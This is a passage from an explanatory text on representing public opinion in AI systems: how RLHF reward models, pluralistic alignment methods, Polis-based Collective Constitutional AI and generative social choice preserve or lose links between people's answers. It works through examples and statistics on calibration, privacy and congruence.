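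This check needs no human answers to the generated questions. If two results are 11.9% apart, at least one of them must be about 6% or more from the real public, but the check doesn't show which one. When Wu and Xiao compared both results with the survey, the error on the race questions was 30.7% in one order and 24.2% in the other.

Agreement between orders doesn't prove accuracy, either. Predicting both answers from the first question alone gives the same result in any order, but its error was 23.1%. Letting Jev see its earlier answer increased the error in both orders. The increase was 7.6 percentage points in the worse order, where Jev greatly exaggerated the connection between the two opinions.

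Jev made a similar mistake even with real answers to work from. Among men who said they had traditional values, it predicted that 16% would consider men and women basically similar in what they are good at in the workplace, but 56% did in the survey. For other men, its prediction of 81% was close to the actual 78%.

Wu and Xiao tested one version of one model, and only two sets of questions in both orders, so 9% to 12% may not be typical. The fault can't arise in a latent class generator. *Synthesizing geocodes to facilitate access to detailed geographical information* (2018) notes that order doesn't matter there, because answers are independent once the class is known. Huang and colleagues reduce the problem by using a new random order for each candidate. Averaging over orders defines a single joint distribution, though not necessarily the right one.

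### When nobody has answered both questions

If no one has answered both questions in a pair, a copula has no data from which to estimate their correlation, and a latent class model has no data that links them directly. Reweighting doesn't help either. In the worked example, the odds ratio of 15 came entirely from the second model's proposal. If the real odds ratio were 1/15, the splits would be identical but only 10% of people would say yes to both questions, and reweighting would still give 40%.

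The assumption that a third question explains the whole connection between two others failed for credit-card debt and car loans. Jev did even worse there, estimating that 16% to 17% of people had both debts when the true figure was 28.0%, partly because it underestimated how common each debt was.

A model trained on other people or other questions replaces this assumption with a different one, that the connections it learned also hold in the new case. They may well do so, but only linked answers from the new case can confirm it. When both the countries and the questions were new, FullRespondent-LLM's error on combinations was 0.045, five times its error for familiar questions in new countries. (Some of the increase may come from the particular questions.)

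Researchers can collect the missing answers without asking everyone every question. They could divide 20 questions into four blocks of five and give each person two blocks. The six possible pairs of blocks would cover every pair of questions, while each person answered only ten. With 1,000 people, about 167 would answer any two questions from different blocks, and the margin of error for their correlation would be about 0.15. Reducing it to 0.06 would take around 6,000 people. Even then, nobody would have answered questions from three different blocks, so the survey would miss any pattern that appears only in three such answers together.

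## How can votes become a training signal without losing who agreed with what?

To collect opinions for training, developers usually show participants two replies to the same prompt and ask them to vote for the better one. The developers use many of these votes to train a *reward model*, which scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). When someone votes on 40 pairs of replies, the record that all 40 votes came from the same person is often lost before the chatbot learns from them.

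### Where the link disappears

Suppose people in two towns compare replies to two prompts, one about speed limits and one about a sugar tax. For each prompt, one reply puts the common good first and the other puts liberty first. In the first town, half the people prefer the common-good reply to both prompts, and the other half prefer the liberty reply to both. In the second town, half prefer the common-good reply on speed limits and the liberty reply on the sugar tax, and the other half prefer the reverse. In both towns, the votes on each prompt split 50/50.

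A typical training process loses the difference between the towns in up to three steps:

1. *Dropping identities.* The developer saves each vote as a separate row, with nothing to show which rows came from the same person. The files from the two towns are now identical.
2. *Pooling.* The developer combines the votes on each comparison into one figure. Many datasets keep only the majority's choice, which loses the split as well.
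3. *Averaging into one score.* The developer fits a single reward model to everyone's votes.

The last step normally uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which

share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

If 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B, A's score has to be about 0.41 higher than B's. Training then exaggerates this small lead by multiplying the odds of A by exp(0.41/β), where β controls how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. If both replies were equally likely before training and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, so the chatbot gives A 98% of the time. With one score for everybody, the chatbot ends up giving the majority's answer to each prompt, even if nobody holds all of those answers.

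A developer can avoid the exaggeration by training on the share of people who chose each answer. Jo (2026) did this with a small Llama model and Pew questions in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. On questions the model had not seen in training, the method reduced the average Wasserstein distance between its answers and the human splits from 0.22 to 0.13. But the training measures error on each question separately and adds up the results, so a model could match every split perfectly and still get wrong which answers the same people tend to give.

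### Several reward functions instead of one

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the disagreement by training several reward functions, each with a weight. They call such an ensemble *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two replies to a prompt, the weighted share of reward functions preferring one reply equals the share of annotators who do. If 60% of annotators prefer A and there are five equally weighted functions, three of them should score A higher. The ensemble's error is

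error = average of (share of reward functions preferring A − share of annotators preferring A)²

where the average covers prompts and pairs of replies. "Pairwise" refers to pairs of replies, not pairs of questions.

A small ensemble can be enough. Halpern and colleagues prove that for any target error ε, some ensemble with about 1/(4ε) functions achieves it:

1. Pick k annotators at random and give each one's own reward function a weight of 1/k.
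2. If a share p of all annotators prefers A, the share in the sample has a variance of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k).
3. The average error over all such samples is therefore at most 1/(4k), so at least one sample does that well.

An ensemble needs at most 25 functions to reach an error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points, regardless of the number of annotators or prompts. But no efficient algorithm can find a perfect ensemble, even for a single prompt with exactly known shares, unless a famous conjecture in computer science (that P ≠ NP) is false.

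An accurate ensemble could still include a reward function that most people would find appalling. Halpern and colleagues therefore give each function a disagreement score, the chance that it and a random annotator prefer different replies. They call a function an outlier if its score is above

β × (lowest possible score) + (β + 1) × √ε

where β is now a number of at least 2 that the developer chooses. They prove that outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that the developer can remove them while keeping the error to at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

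This safeguard can also remove an ordinary minority. Suppose 90% of people agree with each other on every comparison and the other 10% always take the opposite side. Two functions with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 match this public perfectly. The minority's function disagrees with 90% of votes and the majority's with 10%, so at a β of 5 the limit is 50% and the safeguard removes the minority's function. The error rises only from 0 to 0.01, well below the guaranteed maximum of 0.0625. When the public is evenly divided, the safeguard removes no functions because none can exceed the limit.

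### How well the ensembles did

Halpern and colleagues build each ensemble by training its functions one at a time. They train the first on the vote shares and each later one on the remaining errors, readjusting all the weights after each addition. They trained eight functions on each of four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Votes per comparison | Average share siding with the majority |
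|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

(The votes in PersonalLLM came from ten existing reward models instead of people.)

On held-out prompts, two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could have, and the improvement levelled off at around six. However, the comparison treats a single function as predicting 100% support for its preferred reply, which is a poor estimate when people disagree. If a share m sides with the majority, the single function's error is at least (1 − m)². Two exactly opposite functions with equal weights always predict 50/50, so their error is (m − 0.5)². This is lower by 0.75 − m, so this useless pair would beat the best single function whenever the average majority is below 75%, as it is in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. The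 objection is weaker for the other two datasets.

So few votes per comparison also limit what the experiments can establish. If people are evenly divided, the split among four annotators typically differs from the true split by 25 percentage points.

Halpern and colleagues also had the functions rank 100 replies to each of 50 prompts. The rankings differed noticeably, though least among the functions trained on the Reddit summaries. So the functions were distinct, but the test doesn't show whether any of them ranks replies as a real person would.

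### What calibration leaves open

A reward function scores the replies to every prompt, so it gives a complete answer profile, and an ensemble of reward functions is a small generated public. Pairwise calibration means that, for each pair of replies, the share of functions preferring one reply matches the share of people who prefer it. For the two towns, one calibrated ensemble has a function that favours the common good on both prompts and a function that favours liberty on both. Another has a function that favours the common good on the first prompt and liberty on the second, and a function that does the reverse. Both ensembles have zero calibration error in both towns, and so does any mixture of the two.

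Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that, without annotator identities, infinitely many populations would produce the same vote shares, so no method can recover the real population from those shares. They aim only to find an ensemble that fits them.

The ambiguity remains even within a single prompt. Suppose half of the annotators rank three replies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. The annotators split 50/50 on every pair, and B is nobody's favourite. If the rankings were B, A, C and C, A, B instead, they would still split 50/50 on every pair, but B would be the favourite of half of them. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons of two replies can't settle such questions, and suggest asking people to rank longer lists.

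Ensembles of about the same small size can also roughly preserve pairs of opinions. The proof draws whole annotators at random, so the same calculation works for combinations. The share of k random annotators who prefer the common-good reply to both prompts also has a variance of at most 1/(4k). But a developer who has discarded the annotators' identities can't tell which ensembles preserve these pairs.

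Training will still link opinions on different questions in some way. A function that has learned to favour common-good replies about speed limits may favour similar wording about sugar, because the underlying language model represents the two replies similarly. That is the exact opposite of how participants' opinions are linked in the second town. Personas tend to make opinions too coherent, so it would be unwise to assume that a language model fills in the missing links correctly.

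Halpern and colleagues suggest training a separate chatbot on each reward function in the ensemble. For distributional behaviour, they suggest choosing one of these chatbots at random for each request, which has the same drawback as the fresh draws in Dana's city. Keeping one chatbot per conversation would avoid this drawback, but its combination of opinions would be only as realistic as its reward function.

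### Keeping each person's votes together

Other methods use a code for each participant, so the model can learn from all of that person's votes together. The code doesn't have to reveal who the person is.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) sorts people into groups and trains one reward model per group. It repeatedly puts each person in the group whose reward model best predicts all of their votes, then retrains each model on its group's votes. Finally, it trains a single chatbot to make the lowest group reward as high as possible.

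They tested this on simulated annotators played by GPT-4. With a single reward model, minority preferences suffered as the minority shrank:

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

With a 10:1 majority, the model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss. When Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 simulated users from two groups, their method sorted every user into the correct group after four rounds. The resulting chatbot's replies beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A chatbot trained on a single reward with a 10:1 majority won 55% and 45% of the time, respectively.

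The links between votes help to identify the groups, but the method still produces only one chatbot. That chatbot can satisfy both groups if they want compatible things, such as cheerful film reviews and short ones, which was another test of the method. It can't satisfy both if they want opposite answers to a yes/no question. The method also gives each group a single reward function, so it treats disagreement within a group as noise. If a developer used these functions to simulate group members, most would agree with their group far too often. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) relaxes a different assumption, that the groups have nothing in common, by having all the reward models share a set of learned features.

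*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces groups with a list of hidden numbers for each user. One network estimates these numbers from several of the user's votes. A reward model then uses them to score replies to other prompts. The table shows how often three kinds of GPT-2-based reward model predicted a user's choice.

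| | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|
| One score for everyone | 49.8% | 53.5% |
| A distribution of scores, without identities | 49.6% | 52.9% |
| Hidden numbers for each user | 74.8% | 61.5% |

This accuracy depends on how each person's votes relate to one another, but calibration error does not. *Distributional preference learning*, the method in the middle row, represents how much people disagree about a reply but not who is on which side. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it preserves differences that an ordinary reward model averages away, yet here it did no better than that model.

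Real people would be harder to predict than these simulated users. Each simulated user judged every reply by one quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, and Poddar and colleagues removed comparisons on which all users agreed. The simulated users are therefore more like people who always side with one camp than like ordinary citizens, whose opinions are only loosely connected.

The PAL method (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) lets people fall between groups. It places replies in a space and assumes that each user prefers the replies nearest to their ideal point. This point is a weighted average of a few prototypes, so a user could be 70% one type and 30% another. The prototypes are the same for everyone, and a new user's votes determine only the weights. PAL therefore suits a public with few pure partisans better than methods that use strict groups. However, having few prototypes still limits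 which combinations of opinions the model can represent.

Several newer methods keep this basic design. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) describes a family of methods that combine features shared by all users with separate weights for each user, and works out how diverse the users must be for a system to learn what each prefers. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) instead turns a user's choices into a written persona for the reward model. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses guided reflection to elicit users' values.

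In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) try to personalise a system without knowing voters' identities. For each anonymous vote, they calculate how the preferred option differs from the rejected one, then look for the main directions in which these differences vary. A new user's answers to a few questions determine how much weight each direction gets. Kalra and colleagues report better predictions than Poddar and colleagues' method in simulated driving and robotics tasks.

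This is consistent with the result about infinitely many populations, because the anonymous votes supply only the directions, and the links come from the new user's own answers. The method can adapt to Dana once she has answered some questions, but it can't determine how many of her neighbours share her combination of views.

The same caution applies to the methods that use identities, since developers mostly test whether those methods serve one user well. To represent a public, a developer would also need the hidden numbers or weights of a representative sample.

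### From opinion groups to written principles

Participants can also vote on written rules, as they did in Collective Constitutional AI. That vote ran in 2023 on Polis, an open-source website where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass. Nobody votes on everything, so the table of votes, with a row per person and a column per statement, is mostly empty. Polis finds opinion groups in four steps:

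1. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each empty cell with the statement's average.
2. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most, to place everyone on a two-dimensional map.
3. It moves people who cast few votes away from the centre, because all those filled-in averages make them look more moderate than they are.
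4. It runs a clustering program for two to five groups and keeps the number that separates people most clearly.

Polis therefore always reports at least two groups, even if opinion varies smoothly. It then measures *group-informed consensus* by multiplying one fraction per group:

consensus = product over groups of (agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

Suppose two groups each cast 100 votes on a statement. If 70 votes in each group are "agree", the consensus is 0.48. If 95 are "agree" in one group and 45 in the other, the total is still 140 agree votes, but the consensus falls to 0.42.

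In the 2023 vote, participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and Polis sorted them into two groups. Moderators removed some statements, such as duplicates and irrelevant or hateful ones. Anthropic then selected the statements with enough consensus across the groups, merged similar ones, and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between replies. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with the list Anthropic's staff had written. The public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

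The links between people's votes affected which statements made the list, but the list doesn't record those links. The selection also removed the contested statements. Anthropic then trained a model by having an AI compare replies according to the listed principles. At that stage, nothing recorded who had supported which principles, or that there had been two groups. Anthropic found that the model was less biased on nine social dimensions than one trained on the staff's list, and about as good at language and maths. Those tests don't measure whether the model represents the combinations of opinions that people hold.

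This was a reasonable way to find rules that most people could accept, but a chatbot built this way would represent the two groups poorly, because the method is designed to leave out what divides them.

Later projects kept more data on each person's answers, but still used it mainly to write a single set of rules, like Anthropic's list. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in different countries to rank replies to contentious prompts. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and then used the results to change some passages. OpenAI also published the data with each participant's rankings linked, so other researchers can study which preferences go together.

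### How many people voted on both statements?

Even if a developer keeps every link, a sparse table may contain too few of them. Suppose 1,000 participants each vote on 40 of 200 statements, chosen at random. About 200 people vote on each statement, enough to estimate a 50/50 split to within about 7 percentage points. But the chance that a person votes on two particular statements is

(40 × 39) / (200 × 199) ≈ 3.9%

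so only about 39 people vote on both. The standard error of a correlation near zero is roughly 1/√n, or 0.16 here. If the true correlation were 0.15, the average for American political issues, the estimate would have the wrong sign about one time in six. There are also 19,900 pairs of statements. If none of them were really connected, about 1,000 would still pass the usual test of statistical significance. And only seven or eight people vote on any particular three statements.

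Getting 1,000 people for every pair would take about 25,500 participants. A cheaper solution is to have everyone vote on the same 20 contested statements, and on 20 of the other 180 at random. The number of votes stays the same, but they are more useful for studying the disputes that matter:

| Pair of statements | 40 random: people per pair (standard error) | 20 shared, 20 random: people per pair (standard error) |
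|---|---|---|
| Both among the 20 | 39 (0.16) | 1,000 (0.03) |
| One among the 20 | 39 (0.16) | 111 (0.09) |
| Neither among the 20 | 39 (0.16) | 12 (0.29) |

Someone has to choose the shared statements, ideally after a pilot vote that shows which ones divide people.

Identifying opinion groups takes less overlap than estimating individual correlations, because groups combine evidence from many statements. In the looser two-camp public, where loyalty is 0.65, an analyst who knows how each camp votes still puts 17% of people in the wrong camp after seeing ten votes from each person. With 40 votes each on contested statements, that falls to about 3%. Sparse votes can therefore identify broad camps fairly well while providing little evidence about whether any two opinions go together within them.

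### What the records need, and what they cost

A dataset that preserves combinations of opinions should include:

- a random code for each participant, the same on all of their votes;
- the exact statements or replies they saw, including any changes in wording;
- every pass, kept separate from statements they never saw;
- how the software chose what to show them, since popular or divisive statements may reach different people;
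- the order and time of the votes, with a few repeated questions to measure noise;
- how participants were recruited, and any weights needed to match the population.

Developers should keep the codes even if they plan to use a method that ignores them, because they can remove the codes later but can't reconstruct them from the vote shares.

Linked votes are harder to anonymise, however, because a combination of opinions can identify someone even without a name. Suppose 1,000 participants all vote on the same 20 statements, each of which splits them 50/50, and that answers to different statements are unrelated. If someone knows 15 of a colleague's answers, there is a 97% chance that only the colleague's voting record matches, and that record would reveal all of the colleague's other votes. Correlated answers make people less distinctive, but unusual combinations would still stand out. Votes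 can also reveal political or religious beliefs, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive.

A developer could keep the linked rows private and publish a table for each pair of statements, showing how many people gave each combination of answers. With 1,000 people per pair, these tables would be enough to estimate correlations or fit a Gaussian copula, and they would make it much harder to follow one person across the whole list. Outsiders couldn't use the tables to check patterns among three or more opinions. In the fully random design, some cells would contain only a few people, so the developer would have to hide those cells or add noise to them.

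## Does fair representation require whole sets of opinions to be preserved?

Keeping each person's answers linked costs money and reduces privacy somewhat, so a developer needs a good reason to do it. Whether there is one depends on what fair representation requires. There are four possible requirements, each harder for the developer to meet than the one before.

### Four requirements

The least demanding standard is to match the split of opinion on each question. Ordinary polls supply the data, and anyone can check the result. The splits are enough for any decision that takes one question at a time, and for finding the set of rules that leaves the fewest disagreements with voters. However, a public made up of two hostile camps can look like a group of moderates under this standard.

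A developer could also require that no generated respondent or set of rules contradict itself. Nobody can follow contradictory rules, and contradictions can be found by logic, without a survey. But someone has to decide what counts as a contradiction, which was already difficult for the two statements about the common good and individual liberty. The requirement can also conflict with matching the public's split on each question. In Converse's budget example, a consistent person can want at most two of the three things (more spending, less revenue and a better balance). If 70% of the public wants each one, people want 2.1 of them on average, so at least 10% must want all three. Any generated public that matches those percentages must therefore include some respondents who contradict themselves.

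Matching the correlations between pairs of questions would show which disputes have the same people on each side, and so whether conceding one would satisfy anyone. A survey of ordinary size can measure these correlations, but the method requires linked data. Pairwise correlations also leave out much of how larger sets of opinions combine, so even a copula that matched every correlation produced too many complete partisans.

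The most demanding requirement is to match whole answer profiles. A system that did this could answer any later question about combinations of answers, including ones nobody had thought of when the survey ran. But 20 yes/no questions allow more than a million profiles, and a survey of 1,000 people can observe fewer than one in a thousand of them. The developer has to either reuse real people's records, which threatens their privacy, or trust a statistical model to fill in the rest. Real profiles also contain contradictions, so a system can't always be both faithful to them and consistent.

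### People or questions?

The choice between these requirements depends partly on whether a system should represent people or their answers to separate questions.

The argument for preserving whole sets of opinions is that an opinion's meaning depends partly on the reasons behind it. Suppose two people oppose assisted dying. One also opposes the death penalty, because she thinks the state should never help to end a life. The other supports the death penalty, because he thinks murderers give up a protection that innocent people keep. A poll on assisted dying would count their answers as identical, although they would disagree about many other things. A generator that draws each answer separately combines answers without regard to the reasons that connect them, so it may produce a set of opinions that nobody would defend as a whole, even though each opinion has supporters.

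This is a good argument for keeping people's reasons, but a weaker one for keeping their yes/no answers together. A profile doesn't record why someone holds that combination of views, and if Converse was right, most people couldn't explain it.

The argument for matching opinions one question at a time is that people can get what they want on one question without getting what they want on the others. Someone who wants a bus lane benefits from it whether or not the city raises parking charges. Under a voting system called liquid democracy, people can delegate their vote on transport to one person and their vote on health to another, so nobody needs a representative who shares all their opinions. Opinions may also go together more because of party competition than because of conviction. If two opinions go together only because a party once needed the voters who held each of them, it isn't obvious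 that fairness requires a chatbot to keep them together.

Someone who favours representing people can answer that a link between opinions still shows who opposes whom, even if political parties created it. A mediator who ignored the link would misjudge which compromises could work. This answer is convincing when a system describes or simulates the public, but less so when a company chooses rules, because the aim then is to give people as much of what they want as possible, and where their opinions came from matters less.

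### What voters want from politicians

Political scientists have had a similar argument about *congruence*, the similarity between what voters want and what their representatives do. *Measuring representation* (Louwerse and Andeweg, 2020) reviews ways of measuring it, such as comparing positions on a single left–right scale or on specific issues.

The two can give opposite results. Ahler and Broockman, in *The Delegate Paradox*, illustrate this with five real constituents of Adam Schiff, then a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives. The five were in the middle of the survey sample from his district on a left–right scale. The table shows their positions on five bills from 2009, along with Schiff's votes and those of an imaginary moderate. "Yes" is the liberal position on each bill.

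| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's health insurance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Economic stimulus | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clean energy | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Health care reform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

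The voters took the liberal position 72% of the time on average. The moderate did so 80% of the time and Schiff 100%, so the moderate is much closer to the voters on a left–right scale. But Schiff agrees with 18 of their 25 answers, compared with 17 for the moderate, and three of the five voters agree with Schiff more often than with the moderate. (Ahler and Broockman report the moderate's agreement as 64%, but the answers in their table give 68%.) Using a similar invented example in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, Broockman (2015) points out that a politician could score better on such a scale by taking any two positions that most constituents reject.

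Voter 2 shares all of the moderate's opinions, but none of the five voters shares all of Schiff's. Requiring a representative's full set of opinions to match a real person's would therefore select the moderate, even though most of these voters agree more with Schiff.

Ahler and Broockman found the same pattern across the House, using six years of a large election survey that asked people about bills Congress had voted on. Politicians who followed their district's majority on every bill would still have looked polarised, and more so than their constituents. However, *What Would Delegates Do?* (2019) shows that such politicians are much more extreme than the median voter only in districts that lean left or right, not in evenly divided ones. The paradox therefore can't excuse an extreme representative of an evenly divided district.

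Ahler and Broockman tested whether people prefer politicians who match them on individual issues or on overall ideology. They first asked Americans 27 yes/no policy questions. Two months later, 132 of these people chose between two invented politicians, each with positions on four of the issues. One politician agreed with the person on all four but had a different overall ideology, while the other disagreed on all four but had a similar ideology. About 67% chose the politician who agreed with them on the issues. The ideological match was no more popular in a separate group that was shown where the two politicians stood on a left–right scale, with 29% choosing it.

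This is good evidence against reducing people to a point on a scale, but weak evidence on whether combinations matter. The politician who agreed with a person on all four issues necessarily had that person's exact combination of positions too. Matching every answer differs from matching the combination only when one representative or one set of rules has to serve several people. To test whether voters care about combinations, researchers would have to keep the number of agreements the same and vary whether the positions fit together.

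Studies of legislation also suggest that people judge representatives partly on separate issues. In *Congressional Representation*, Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki (2022) linked representatives' votes on 44 bills in Congress to constituents' beliefs about those votes and their ratings of the representatives. They found that constituents hold representatives accountable for these votes. Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes in referendums on the same laws, which shows whether a legislator follows the district on one law and ignores it on another. In an earlier version, Matsusaka (2024) reported that 66% of 4,094 votes by legislators agreed with the majority in their district. These laws may not be typical, because opponents had forced referendums on all of them.

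Broockman's own surveys help explain why a single scale works so badly. He asked about 12 issues and offered seven positions on each, with the usual Democratic position at 3 and the usual Republican one at 5. When 515 people answered again later, the average correlation between their two answers on the same issue was 0.56, compared with 0.13 between answers on different issues. If we treat 0.56 as the reliability of each question, correcting for noise raises the correlation between issues only to about 0.23. People therefore have lasting opinions on particular issues that we can't infer from their other opinions.

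Broockman also found that people with mixed views are often not moderate. On a typical issue, about 45% of the public chose a position more extreme than either party's, yet most people's average answer was close to the middle. These figures depend on the wording of the seven positions. Someone who wants very high taxes on the rich and a complete ban on abortion would look moderate on average, but a simulated centrist would be a poor substitute for that person.

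### Stereotypes, mixed views and old alliances

Preserving whole sets of opinions also has dangers. A system that has learned which opinions go together may assume that a particular user holds the usual combination. That assumption would often be wrong, because most people's opinions are only loosely connected. Personas that exaggerate partisanship would make such guesses seem much more reliable than they are.

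The remedy is to use correlations to describe populations and to ask individuals what they think. If a system needs groups, it can find them from people's votes, as Polis does, which at least avoids judging people by age or race. But a system can still stereotype people by assuming they hold the typical views of their opinion group.

Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, propose replacing demographic personas with roles, such as a clinician or a patient advocate. They define a role by its duties, its sources of evidence and the limits of its authority. They say designers should revise a role when people object to how it represents them, and should not infer a user's protected characteristics. Such roles could produce better advice in a hospital, but a researcher can't learn from a list of duties which opinions real clinicians hold together.

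Accurate profiles would also address the worry that bundles erase people with mixed views, because they would include everyone who departs from a party line, in the right numbers. These people disappear when a developer compresses the profiles into a few types, or when a model learns only the most common combinations. A fair test of a system that claims to preserve bundles therefore checks whether it also preserves the exceptions.

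Preserving bundles of opinions might also entrench today's alliances. If millions of people hear the same bundles from a chatbot, some may come to believe that supporting one policy commits them to another. We don't know how large this effect would be. Splits on single questions go out of date too, so the sensible response to both problems is to date the data, collect it again regularly and present it as a description of what people think.

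Party labels probably need more frequent updating than links between issues, because Americans' opinions became tied to party faster than they became tied to each other. An accurate joint distribution might even weaken old alliances by showing people that they have allies on the other side.

Ratto and colleagues raise a broader objection, drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. He described social life as a set of fields, such as medicine or law, in which some people have more power than others to decide what counts as a legitimate view. A distribution of opinions doesn't show how that power shaped them. For example, a survey might find that most patients are content with ten-minute appointments, without showing that their doctors have told them for years that nothing longer is possible. A chatbot that reproduced the survey perfectly would present the result of that influence as simply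 what patients want.

This objection applies to whole profiles as much as to splits, because linking a patient's answers doesn't show where they came from. Ratto and colleagues suggest telling users which populations and sources contributed to an answer, and weighting contributions by expertise and equity as well as by how common they are. Disclosing the sources seems useful whatever else a developer does. Weighting is riskier because whoever sets the weights can overrule the public, whereas a plain count at least treats everyone equally. Ratto and colleagues leave testing this conceptual proposal to future work.

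### Choosing whole statements in proportion

A system doesn't have to reproduce every profile to represent people as wholes. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, summarise a population in a short list of statements, each expressing a complete view of a topic. For 100 people and five statements, the procedure is roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads what people have written, and drafts statements for groups of people with similar views.
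2. The model predicts how well each person would think each statement captures their view. The procedure picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is highest.
3. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, sets them aside, and repeats the process with everyone else.

The aim is a property called *balanced justified representation*. With n people and k statements, each statement has to represent about n/k people, so a group of that size is large enough to deserve a statement. The list fails if, for some rating θ, at least n/k people would all rate some other statement θ or higher, while all of them rate their assigned statements below θ. Fish and colleagues prove that their procedure always achieves this property if the model drafts and predicts perfectly.

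Fish and colleagues tested the procedure on abortion policy. One sample of 100 Americans supplied the opinions, and a second sample of 100 rated the five resulting statements. They then assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating, and 84 people thought their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". When they instead gave GPT-4o everyone's responses and asked for five statements, the figure was 78. Most of the success therefore came from the model's ability to summarise, and the voting theory added a little. Assigning people after seeing their ratings also inflates both figures.

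Fish and colleagues considered letting each statement cover only one aspect of a view, so that several statements together could represent a person. They rejected this because it would produce vague, inoffensive statements that reveal little about how people disagree. This is a practical argument for representing people's whole views instead of their answers to separate questions, at least when the aim is to describe a debate.

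The argument is harder to extend to many topics at once. A group needs 20% of the population to deserve one of five statements. About 17% of people in the loyal two-camp public hold all ten of the first camp's positions, and about 0.7% do in the looser public, where loyalty is 0.65. Statements covering ten unrelated topics would fit hardly anyone exactly, so a developer would need a separate list for each topic, which would again lose the links between topics.

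Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one short statement for each side would make them look equally common. Under the new rule, the nine people's opinion gets nine tenths of the space. A smaller group can then earn a shorter statement instead of none at all. (Simply printing the percentages would show how common each opinion is in far fewer words.)

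Boehmer and colleagues tried this on three sets of drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. Their lists scored 3.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for four simpler methods. However, these scores are GPT-4o's predictions of what people would think, and nobody asked the people themselves. Boehmer and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge or omit some viewpoints, and that participants could manipulate it through what they write.

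Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions. Participants would vote on the model's list and on statements written by other participants, and the organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements revealed a large group that the list failed to represent. This replaces the model's predictions with real votes, but it can't detect a viewpoint that nobody has written down.

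### A user who fits neither party

Suppose Rosa, an American voter, wants stricter gun laws, higher taxes on the rich, tighter limits on abortion, and less immigration. She asks an assistant which of three candidates would suit her.

| | Guns: stricter | Taxes on the rich: higher | Abortion: tighter limits | Immigration: less | Agreements with Rosa | Liberal positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
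| Rosa | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | 2 of 4 |
| Democrat | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 | 4 of 4 |
| Republican | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | 0 of 4 |
| Centrist | No | No | No | No | 0 | 2 of 4 |

An assistant that placed everyone on a left–right scale would recommend the centrist, who disagrees with her about everything. If it compared their views issue by issue instead, it would find the other two tied and could then ask her which issues matter most to her.

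The public's opinions hardly matter for this advice. If the assistant drew its own positions from national splits in opinion, Rosa would get a random stranger's preferences. Her views don't contradict each other, so the assistant has no reason to treat them as confusion to correct. If she hasn't mentioned climate policy, it should ask, because her other answers are a poor basis for a guess.

Rosa's own combination of views does matter, along with her reasons for it. Suppose she explains that she wants limits on both guns and abortion because protecting life comes first. If she then asks about a referendum on assisted dying, an assistant that knows her reason could guess that she might oppose it. An assistant that had stored only four separate answers would have no basis for that guess, and party patterns would be little help because half of her views match each party's. Even an assistant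 that knows her reason should check with her, since she may think a choice about one's own death is different.

The public's joint distribution matters if Rosa wants to know how many people agree with her, perhaps to start a local group. Suppose her town has 10,000 adults and each of the four questions splits them 50/50. If the answers are unrelated, about 625 people share her exact combination. If the town consists of two party camps with a loyalty of 0.65, about 520 do. With a loyalty of 0.9, only 81 do. Rosa can't work out from the splits alone which of these towns she lives in.
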